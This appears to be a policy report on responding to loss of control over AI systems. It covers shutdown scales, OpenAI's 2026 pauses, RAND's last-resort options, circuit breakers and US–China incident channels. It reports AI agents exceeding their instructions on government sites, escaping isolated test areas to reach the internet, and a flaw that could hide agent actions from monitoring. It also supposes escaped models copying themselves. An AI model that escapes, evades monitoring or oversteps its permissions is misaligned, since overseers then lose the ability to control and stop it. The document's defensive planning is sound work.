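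Requiring the judge's approval beforehand, instead of the 24-hour review afterwards, would prevent more mistakes, but it would give the model perhaps two more hours to copy itself. Allowing the review afterwards makes sense only if the company can reverse the disconnection. Reconnecting a server is usually easy, but it would not undo the harm to a patient whose hospital system was running on it. The minister would therefore need to know what else was on the server before signing.

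## Stopping the system and keeping essential services running

The cloud company can usually tell a minister which customers share the Manchester server, but it may not know that one of them runs a clinic's appointment system. Gaps like this matter because responders who don't know exactly where an AI system is running have to switch off more machines to be sure of stopping it.

Suppose a data centre has 1,000 customers, and one of them is an escaped model renting machines under an unknown name. Disconnecting the whole building would cut off 999 innocent customers. If investigators spent two hours checking billing records and narrowed the search to ten accounts, only nine innocent customers would lose service, but the model would have two more hours to copy itself elsewhere.

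### Four scales of shutdown

| Option | Who can do it | What they must know | Time once they decide | What it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a run | The developer | Which run is misbehaving, and that it is theirs | Minutes | Research, or customers who use the model |
| Cut off an account or server | The cloud company | Which machines the system is using | Minutes to hours | Other work on the same machines |
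| Isolate a network | The organisation that operates it, such as a hospital or port | Which connections the system could use, and which ones services depend on | Minutes with practice, otherwise hours or days | Payments, remote suppliers and outside data |
| Shut down data centres, networks or power across a region | A government, acting through many companies | That narrower measures will not work, and what else will fail | Hours to days | Most services in the region |

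The times are rough estimates, and preparation could change them a great deal. For example, a developer can stop all of its models quickly only if it has a complete list of where they are running. OpenAI did not have one in July, when staff found another copy of the Hugging Face models six days after they thought they had shut everything down.

A cloud company can suspend a machine instead of deleting it, which preserves the evidence for investigators. The company normally can't see what its customers are computing, so it depends on someone else to identify which machine to suspend.

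A hospital that isolates its network blocks outside commands and prevents an AI system inside from sending out copies of itself. The system keeps running, however, so staff may also have to stop using it and do its work by hand. They would want to know beforehand whether isolating the network would also cut off orders to the blood bank.

A wider shutdown would also need legal powers that many governments have never tested. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) expects an abrupt step from closing one data centre to closing many, because a system that has spread beyond one site has probably spread to many, so closing two or three would seldom be enough.

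### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

So far, the developers of AI systems have usually been the ones to stop them. The fullest account of this is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). Much of it concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | July, straight after the Hugging Face incident | Varied, because staff cleared each workload separately |
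| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Summer, announced on 18 August | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Longer than two weeks |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the restart date of the largest run and reports that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. The last row is based on The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

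OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August without a government order. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay it.

The direct cause of OpenAI's September training pause was a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause was already five days old when the company announced it. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the announcement came just hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites the previous summer. That timing makes it easy to mistake the agents'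 actions on those websites for the direct cause of the pause.

During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research environments. The agents escaped from isolated test areas, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before training resumed. The pause therefore did some good, but the escapes showed that the isolation was still inadequate after the August improvements. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

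For a planner, the most useful change is OpenAI's new rule on alerts. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. Stopping is now the default, which it was not in June, so engineers no longer have to prove that the danger is real. The process is still slow compared with the agents, since one that acted every ten seconds could take 360 actions in the full hour.

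These precautions cost money. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack at $4 million to $15 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Neither figure includes the cost of delaying new models, which is probably the larger deterrent to pausing.

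The pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop its own training for days or weeks and restart it. OpenAI controlled the machines and could keep serving customers during them. Pausing training would not stop a model that had copied itself to rented computers in several countries, or one that hospitals used every hour.

The company also chose when to stop, when to resume and what to publish. Gina Neff, who runs a technology and democracy centre at the University of Cambridge, called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to tbreak. The pauses were real, but a government cannot rely on a company being willing to repeat them, particularly if a competitor is about to overtake it.

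The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require developers to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train and that operators offer to others, but not incidents during structured testing, so it probably would not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would be more useful if it also applied to internal models, because developers run these models with the fewest safeguards.

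### RAND's three last resorts

A developer's off switch does not work once a model runs on machines that nobody can identify. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do worldwide, alone and at short notice, if a rogue AI had spread around the globe and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. It considers three options and finds none of them reliable.

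A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden voltages in wires and circuits. Near the pulse's peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy small components. A windowless building with metal walls would reduce that to about 50 volts. Data centres may have similar protection, but nobody can find out how much without detonating a weapon.

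The pulse from each detonation is also strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Power grids are more exposed than well-shielded computers because long cables collect more of the energy. The attack could therefore harm people more than the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

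**An internet shutdown.** Vermeer discusses three ways to attempt this:

- The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes by which data finds its way. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act together.
- The 12 organisations behind the internet's central address book could switch it off. Nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But stored copies of the addresses would keep most services working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead.
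- Crews could disconnect the physical links. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 undersea cables, existing or planned, so a complete disconnection is unrealistic.

A partial disconnection is more plausible. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and key groups of cables would disrupt most internet traffic. Satellites and private links would still work but might be much slower. Copying a one-terabyte model would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. A partial shutdown could therefore greatly slow the spread of a large model. It would do much less to stop existing copies from coordinating, because short messages need little capacity.

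No version of the shutdown would remove copies that were already running. People would have to find those copies without using the internet themselves.

One type of **specialised counter-AI** would spread through computers and use up their processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. Another would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Both are speculative, and either might itself escape control. Gruetzemacher adds that an effective tool of the second type would probably need as few restraints as its target, and suggests using one only after other measures have confined the rogue system.

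Vermeer calls the analysis preliminary, and its scope is deliberately narrow. It excludes anything that requires long negotiations with other countries, as well as local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which Vermeer thinks would probably be better wherever responders can identify the target. The paper is a strong argument against relying on a dramatic last-minute solution, but readers can learn little from it about whether 20 prepared governments could contain the same system together. Gruetzemacher's support for its conclusions is not fully independent, since he was one of its peer reviewers.

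### Costly recovery and impossible recovery

The International AI Safety Report changed its definition of loss of control in 2026 to cover cases where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher treats the two as separate planning problems.

A response plan has no value if recovery is impossible, so governments have to spend money beforehand to keep recovery possible. Gruetzemacher's examples rely on physical and mathematical limits, which hold however clever the system is. Robots could have hardware that stops them from working unless people regularly renew their cryptographic permission. Power stations could have a manual shutdown control and a restart procedure that requires two people to be present.

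If recovery is extremely costly but still possible, responders contain the system, neutralise it so that it can't return, and then restore services. Neutralising it matters because the system could have left dormant copies on devices that nobody checked, and lifting a shutdown too early may undo the containment. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" until technicians have examined them.

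Containment depends on whether the event is accidental or adversarial. Accidental events arise from how systems interact, such as when trading programs trigger each other. In adversarial events, an AI system works against people.

| Class | Measures for accidental events | Measures for adversarial events |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Automatic stops, isolated test areas and points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular machines |
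| 1: significant restrictions | Emergency shutdown of AI systems across a sector, and separation of national networks | Network shutdowns and denial of computing power |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated international shutdowns | Shutdown of power and production |

The table assumes that officials know which column applies to their situation. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework and acknowledges this as a limitation. Until responders knew the cause, they would be largely limited to measures that suit both situations.

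Gruetzemacher proposes that a class of containment becomes justified once the damage from the incident exceeds roughly what the containment itself would cause. If officials applied this to damage already done, they would wait too long. They should compare the cost of the shutdown with the harm it can still prevent. A shutdown is worthwhile if

*p* × *A* > *K*,

where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *A* is the harm that the shutdown would avert, and *K* is the harm that it would cause. Suppose a national network shutdown costs $10 billion and would avert $100 billion of damage. Officials should then order it if *p* is above 10%. If better backups reduced the cost to $4 billion, they could act at anything above 4%, and probably hours earlier.

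Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will hesitate to order a shutdown if they expect it to ruin the country, which is the best argument for including hospital generators and food reserves in the budget of an AI plan. Gruetzemacher also argues that resilience measures are politically easier than slowing AI development. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) supports resilience for a different reason, as a core part of a competitive national AI strategy. A government can support the spending without agreeing with either argument, because backups are worth having whether or not control over AI is ever lost.

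The case for the other budget, which would keep recovery possible, is less certain. Fitting manual controls to every power station would be expensive, and Gruetzemacher does not estimate the price. He also argues that good defences could deter an AI system from trying to take over, because it would be less sure of succeeding. Nobody has shown that a rogue AI would weigh risks much as a cautious human planner would, as this argument assumes.

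A case can also move between the two categories during an event. A model running on three rented servers may be easy to stop at first but impossible to find a few days later. Officials who judged a case impossible too early would lose their best chance to stop the model, so the label should be used in budget discussions but left out of the duty officer's checklist.

### Two sudden failures

Two recent accidents show what *K* might include. Neither had anything to do with AI.

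On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and fail to restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft. The airline Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they had measured. The analytics company Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

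Recovery was slow because a technician often had to repair each computer in person. At 15 minutes per machine, 8.5 million repairs would take more than 2 million working hours. Officials who order AI agents shut down might face the same problem, because the command can reach every machine in seconds but each machine has to be repaired separately.

The Iberian blackout began at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high, and power plants disconnected to protect their equipment. This pushed the voltage up further and made more plants disconnect. Spain lost about 15 gigawatts of generation within five seconds, equal to about 60% of its demand. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Rescuers helped about 35,000 rail passengers. News reports linked at least seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal to the blackout, from causes such as generator fumes and a candle fire.

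Operators restored Portugal's transmission grid in about 12 hours and Spain's in about 16. That is fast for a collapse of this size, but they had a mild spring day, undamaged equipment, and help from France and Morocco. If officials had cut the power deliberately to stop an AI system, they would also have had to check the grid's control computers before trusting them again. A neighbouring country that had shut down its own grid for the same reason could not have helped.

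The CrowdStrike failure didn't cut off electricity, and Spain's blackout left most computers undamaged. A wide shutdown to stop an AI system could disable both power and computers, and the loss of each would make the other harder to restore.

### Keeping services running

Continuity planning begins with the services that people cannot do without for even a few hours. For each one, planners ask what it depends on, how long it can run without those things, and who could do the work another way.

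As a manual fallback, a hospital can print its patient list and medication charts every morning for nurses to use if the computers fail. Working on paper is slower, though. If a ward could admit only six patients an hour instead of ten, the plan would have to specify where the other four should go. Staff also lose skills they never use. If an AI system normally reads the scans, the hospital has to keep enough radiologists in practice to take over, which costs money even when the system is working.

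A backup communications system is separate only if it does not share power, cables or software with the system it replaces. During the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, many mobile masts failed within hours as their batteries ran down, so a second mobile phone on another network was little help. Battery-powered radios worked better. Hospitals, grid operators and ministries could use satellite phones or dedicated radio, provided that someone charges the handsets and tests them every month. Continuity plans and telephone numbers should be kept on paper.

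**Restarting the grid.** Most power stations need electricity to start, so after a complete blackout operators depend on a few "black start" plants that can start without any:

1. A black-start plant, often a hydroelectric dam, starts with its own batteries or diesel engine.
2. Its operators send power along a chosen line to start larger stations.
3. They reconnect customers in small blocks, because supply and demand have to stay balanced.
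4. They link the separate working areas once their frequencies match.

Portugal restarted its grid largely from two such plants. Under a plan for loss of control over AI, engineers would first load clean copies of the control software from offline storage. Gas deliveries also matter, and Gruetzemacher notes that cold countries would be especially vulnerable to losing them in winter.

**Food and medicine.** Shops and pharmacies order stock through digital systems, and the disruption to deliveries can last much longer than the shutdown. Suppose a pharmacy has enough insulin for five days. If a three-day shutdown is followed by a four-day delivery backlog, the pharmacy will have no insulin for two days. Officials could require a larger reserve or give insulin priority when deliveries resume.

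Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, although he says no state has acted on their findings. Some countries keep ordinary reserves. Switzerland, for instance, requires companies to store several months' worth of staple foods and essential medicines. Those reserves would help only if lorries could refuel and shops could accept cash, since card terminals often fail when networks do.

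Governments could tell the public in advance where official instructions will appear in an AI emergency, such as on a particular radio station and on notices outside police stations. During the Iberian blackout, a fabricated news report blaming a Russian cyberattack circulated in Portugal. People would have more reason to doubt what they heard in an AI emergency, because a minister's voice is easy to fake convincingly. Genuine instructions would appear both on the radio and on the notices, so that nobody had to act on one message alone, and they would never ask for a password or a payment.

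### Circuit breakers

On 19 October 1987, American share prices fell by 22.6% in a day. Stock exchanges responded with circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically when prices fall too far. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, except near the end of the day, and a 20% fall ends trading until the next day. Trading stopped under these rules four times in March 2020 and resumed after 15 minutes each time.

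Stock exchanges can pause trading without consulting a minister because they and their regulator worked out the thresholds beforehand. Everyone can see the index, traders know what will happen, and the pause is short. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could introduce similar stops for accidental AI events now, with little political difficulty, since power grids and nuclear reactors already have them.

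A breaker can also limit losses when agents act faster than people can watch. Suppose agents for a group of freight companies normally pay 30 invoices every ten minutes, each for $5,000. Their bank agrees to suspend all agent payments once it has processed 100 in any ten-minute period. However fast the agents act, they can pay out only $500,000 in that period before the first stop. The bank has to count the payments on its own computers, because an agent might be able to alter the freight companies' records.

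The threshold for an AI circuit breaker needs careful testing. China introduced stock-market circuit breakers on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The two levels were so close that traders rushed to sell after the first halt, before the second could take effect. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators dropped the system. An AI circuit breaker could cause a similar rush if companies hurried to finish their agents' work before an expected stop.

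Automatic stops can also add up to a larger failure, as happened when the Spanish power plants each disconnected to protect themselves. If every bank's breaker reacted to the same signal, a fault at one company could stop payments across a country. Regulators would need to test the breakers together and perhaps delay some of them by a few minutes.

Gruetzemacher argues that a compromised breaker should default to disconnection. That is right for an agent that sends invoices, but disconnecting one that controls a ventilator could kill the patient. Even a proper shutdown may leave a hazard that has to be managed. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the fuel stayed hot. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted. For each AI system, designers have to decide what a safe stopped state is and how to maintain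 it.

A stock market can reopen after 15 minutes because a pause does not make shares more dangerous. An AI system that was working against people might wait for the pause to end. Circuit breakers therefore suit accidents much better than deliberate resistance. In cases of resistance, somebody would have to check the system before turning it back on.

### Misuse and mistakes

A control that can shut down AI systems across a country would be a valuable target. An attacker might steal the codes, or imitate an escaped AI to trick officials into using the control. Officials could do as much damage by using it mistakenly. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of Illumio warns of economic harm if a switch is "triggered too aggressively or without clear standards". Charlotte Wilson of Check Point doubts that a switch would work at all, because responders would first have to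 find every copy of the AI. Both companies sell security products, but the concerns are reasonable.

They apply most strongly to a single national switch. A plan with separate controls at each developer, cloud company and hospital would be slower, but nobody could use one stolen password to stop everything. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act also envisages a graduated response, from slowing a system to shutting it down. Slowing a system would limit the damage from a false alarm while investigators checked it.

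Requiring two officials to approve a shutdown order reduces mistakes but increases the risk that someone whose approval is needed can't be reached. Each official might, for example, have a 1% chance of wrongly approving a shutdown and a 10% chance of being unreachable at night.

| Who must approve | Chance of a wrongful shutdown | Chance that nobody can give the order |
|---|---|---|
| One named official | 1% | 10% |
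| Both of two officials | 0.01% | 19% |
| Any two of three officials | About 0.03% | 2.8% |

The third arrangement is much better than the other two, but the figures hold only if the officials make mistakes independently. At least one official should therefore get the evidence from a different source, such as the cloud company's own engineers.

Planners can also require stricter checks for more damaging measures. One engineer might be allowed to suspend a single server if she can restore it within minutes. Cutting off a region's power should require several approvals, evidence from more than one organisation and confirmation that the region's hospitals have fuel for their backup generators. Restarting a system should require different credentials from stopping it, so that someone who steals one set cannot do both.

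Having no plan would not remove these dangers, because frightened officials could still pressure companies to disconnect systems. But a badly protected shutdown mechanism would be worse than none. A government could test its protections by sending a forged shutdown order to a cloud company at night, with the directors' knowledge, and checking whether the night manager called the ministry to verify the order, using the number on her printed list.

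## Contact between states during an AI emergency

The night manager's list would probably have no phone number for anyone in Shanghai. If the escaped American model also rented a server there, neither the British nor the American government could order anyone to disconnect that server. A Chinese company would have to do it, and someone would first have to tell the company which machine to look for. In an AI emergency, the developer, the servers and the victims can easily be in three different countries, each with a plan that works only inside its own borders.

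An accident can also look like an attack. If the Shanghai copy broke into a Chinese hospital's network to get more computing power, investigators would find an American model stealing passwords from a server paid for through an American account. They would have good reason to suspect American intelligence, much as some of RAND's players suspected China before they learned that AI agents were responsible. Washington might know that it was an accident, but it would need a way to tell Beijing and convince it.

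### Nuclear precedents

Nuclear powers have faced both problems since the 1960s. Four of their arrangements differ in what they require and what they leave for each government to decide.

| Arrangement | What states must do | What they decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | Keep the link working and deliver messages promptly to the head of government | Whether to send anything |
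| US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | Notify the other side immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear detonation, and of unidentified objects on missile warning systems | Whether the incident could lead to nuclear war, without which there is no duty |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | Tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and any state that may be affected what happened, when and exactly where | Whether the radiation could matter abroad, and whether to report accidents with weapons |
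| US–Russian Year 2000 centre, 1999–2000 | Put officers from both countries in one room to watch American data on missile launches | How to act on what the officers report |

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from Nikita Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. It began as a teleprinter link rather than a telephone line. Written messages gave translators time to work and made it harder for a leader to say something careless.

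The hotline was most useful for conveying simple facts. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders could have mistaken the aircraft for the start of an American intervention, so President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that they were only going to investigate. But two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting. The hotline also could not ensure that messages were true. In December 1979 Leonid Brezhnev replied to President Carter that the Afghan government had invited Soviet troops in, although those troops had just killed its leader.

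The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union added a duty to report nuclear incidents. Much of its wording would suit AI, because a government must report even an "unexplained" incident without waiting to learn the cause. The side whose weapon is involved must also try to make it harmless. The agreement's weakness is that each side judges the danger for itself. In November 1979, exercise data caused American warning computers to falsely show a massive Soviet attack. Brezhnev complained to Carter a few days later, after the story had reached the press. The agreement arguably did not apply, because no sensor had detected an object. In September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely detected five American missiles, and the public learned of this only in the 1990s.

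After the reactor explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for almost three days, by which time a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted the early-notification convention, which also requires each party to name a contact point that is available around the clock. Japan informed the IAEA about Fukushima on the day of the accident in 2011. In autumn 2017, however, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. The measurements pointed to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no government has reported one as the source.

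Neighbouring states can measure a radioactive cloud themselves and use the results to challenge a denial. The evidence of an escaped AI model is mostly in the records of developers and cloud computing companies, so a government could expect to keep an escape secret for longer.

The joint centre for the Year 2000 problem kept American and Russian officers in contact without either side having to choose to send a message. Officials from both countries feared that a computer fault at midnight might produce a false missile warning or blank a warning screen. From late December 1999 to mid-January 2000, about 20 Russian officers therefore sat beside American ones at an air force base in Colorado, with direct telephone lines to Moscow. No false warning occurred. On New Year's Eve the officers saw three real launches of short-range Russian missiles, fired at Chechnya, and could tell that they threatened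 nobody else.

This is modest evidence, because nobody can say what would have happened without the centre. Its history also shows how much such cooperation depends on politics. Russia broke off talks on Year 2000 problems in the spring of 1999 in protest at NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, and returned in time only because the war ended in June. In 2000 the two presidents agreed to open a permanent version in Moscow, but it never opened, partly because of disputes over taxes and legal liability.

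Even a notice sent in good faith can fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar crews saw a rocket rise from the Norwegian coast, and aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. The rocket was carrying scientific instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice to the radar crews. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal also went to the wrong inbox at first.

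### Networks built in the middle of a crisis

Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, argued in March 2026 that governments should build networks for responding to global crises in advance, but have usually built them during the crisis. It based this on the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19.

Each case supports the argument, though not equally well. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, first met in November 2008, two months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. In April 2009 they created the Financial Stability Board, which watches for risks across the world's banks. The WannaCry ransomware locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries. A British security researcher, who was not acting under any international plan, slowed it on the first day by registering a web address he had found in its code.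 When international agencies launched COVAX, the scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, in 2020, rich countries were already placing their own orders.

But all of these networks built on existing arrangements. G20 finance ministers had been meeting since 1999. The US Federal Reserve could lend dollars to other central banks within days because their staff had worked together for decades. Since 2007, binding World Health Organization rules had required countries to report possible international health emergencies within 24 hours. The organization nevertheless first learned of the outbreak in Wuhan from a notice on a local health authority's website. Building a network early is therefore worthwhile, but a legal duty to report does not ensure that frightened local officials will pass on bad news.

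The choice of cases is also biased, because few people remember a problem as a crisis when an existing network deals with it quickly. The Year 2000 centre was a network built beforehand, but it had a fixed date to work towards. An AI emergency would have no such date, so it is more likely to follow the pattern that Chatham House describes.

This pattern is more dangerous in an AI emergency because events move faster. The G20 summit took place two months after Lehman's collapse, while the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted only three days.

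### The US–China channel

China and the United States have been discussing an emergency channel for AI since 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping supported the idea at a meeting near San Francisco that year. When officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

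In September 2026, China and the United States held what the Chinese Commerce Ministry called their first AI dialogue, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American government's account of what they agreed, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese government's account.

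| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Emergency contact | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

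The accounts differ only on the name. Beijing has not adopted the American term, but its foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Separately, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, which may count as the exchange due by that month. The Korea Times had suggested that the American wording referred to that meeting. Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Xi called for more coordination against safety risks and for AI to stay under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). A day later, US Treasury secretary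 Scott Bessent said that the leaders had agreed to involve humans in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

In these reports, none of the three men described a session of the new dialogue or a working incident channel. Chinese officials did announce that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If AI specialists had met too, the two governments would have had good reason to announce it. Most likely, the leaders talked about AI, but their experts had not yet held a formal session by 20 November.

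The channel was still unfinished shortly before the summit, when Bessent said one aim of the talks was to establish it, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Neither government has published a starting date, a list of the incidents it covers, or the name of an office that will answer.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected it to be an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one into the Medicare portal would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. The quiet copy on a rented server in Shanghai might meet neither, although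 that is when a warning would be most useful. Gomez and colleagues' criteria would cover it because they do not require harm to have occurred.

Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need its own companies to report serious incidents. A report to California's emergency office would not automatically reach whoever staffs a line to Beijing.

The channel's connection to the trade talks could also make it unavailable when it is needed, since officials could suspend the channel to protest against something unrelated. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Even if the channel stays open, a call may go unanswered. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart,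 although a telephone line had linked the two ministries since 2008.

### The case for and against telling a rival early

Early contact could prevent escalation, as Johnson's message about the *Liberty* did, by giving the other side an innocent explanation before it settles on a hostile one. Early contact also saves time, because only the country where a server is located can quickly have it disconnected.

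One objection is that the message reveals weaknesses. Telling Beijing that a model escaped through a particular software flaw would also tell Chinese hackers where to look. Governments can avoid most of this risk by leaving out how the escape happened, which the other side does not need to know to respond.

The model's location is much harder to withhold. A copy of a frontier model on a server in Shanghai would be worth a great deal to a Chinese competitor. If Washington gives the address, the Chinese authorities can disconnect the server and keep the model, and Washington could not verify a promise to delete it. If Washington keeps the address secret, the copy stays online. American officials would have to decide which loss was worse while the model was perhaps still spreading, so they should discuss the choice in an exercise beforehand. The developer should not decide alone, because it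 stands to lose its most valuable asset.

The other side may also disbelieve the message. Suppose machines in China are attacking American power companies, and officials in Washington think an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. Beijing then reports that AI agents have escaped from a Chinese developer. If a government would send such a message in 90% of accidents, but also in 60% of deliberate attacks as a cover story, Washington should raise its estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50% to 60% (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6).

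Now suppose Beijing also sends a list of the accounts and addresses the agents are using. American engineers can compare the list with their own logs within an hour. An accurate list is much more convincing than a denial, because an attacker who sent one would be giving away his own access. If perhaps only 10% of attackers would do that, the chance of an accident rises to 90%, because 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.

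Stopping the attack at a stated time would be even stronger proof, but the government may be unable to do this in a real loss of control, which is the most dangerous case. The receiving government should therefore not treat continued activity as proof of bad faith.

A government could also use the channel to deceive. It might send an incomplete list to protect its best-hidden machines, or include the addresses of a rival's own payment system, hoping that frightened officials would disconnect it. It could report an accident to find out how quickly the other side detects and responds. These dangers come mainly from acting on a message without checking it, so a false message can do little harm if engineers use it only to decide where to look.

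The critics have a stronger case when they doubt early reports. Until OpenAI recognised its own agents at Hugging Face, the US government could not have told anyone whose they were. The affected state would often have to make contact first, and its most useful message might be a question. The 1971 agreement lets either side ask the other for information about an unexplained incident.

On balance, the evidence supports early contact to share a few facts, with no obligation to explain them. Silence also has risks, because the other state's investigators will reach a conclusion anyway.

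### A minimum message between rivals

Two governments that do not trust each other could still agree on a short form. In this invented example, Washington is reporting the Shanghai copy.

| Item | Example | What the sender can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Message 1, 03:20 universal time | Nothing |
| Event | An AI system is acting outside its developer's control and may be in your networks | The model's name and abilities |
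| Where to look | One server address and two account names | How the sender found them |
| State of control | Stopped, partly stopped, not stopped or unknown | Which methods failed |
| The sender's own actions | Civilian engineers are disconnecting machines in Virginia; no forces have changed their alert level | Plans that do not affect the receiver |
| Request | Disconnect the server and keep its disks | Any request, if there is none |
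| Certainty and next contact | Origin probable, cause unknown; next message at 05:20 | The evidence behind the estimate |

The receiver can check the address in its own records and watch the sender's forces with satellites. Giving the time of the next message gives officials a reason to wait two hours before deciding that the other side has gone silent. Washington could leave out the address to protect the model, but then it could hardly ask for help.

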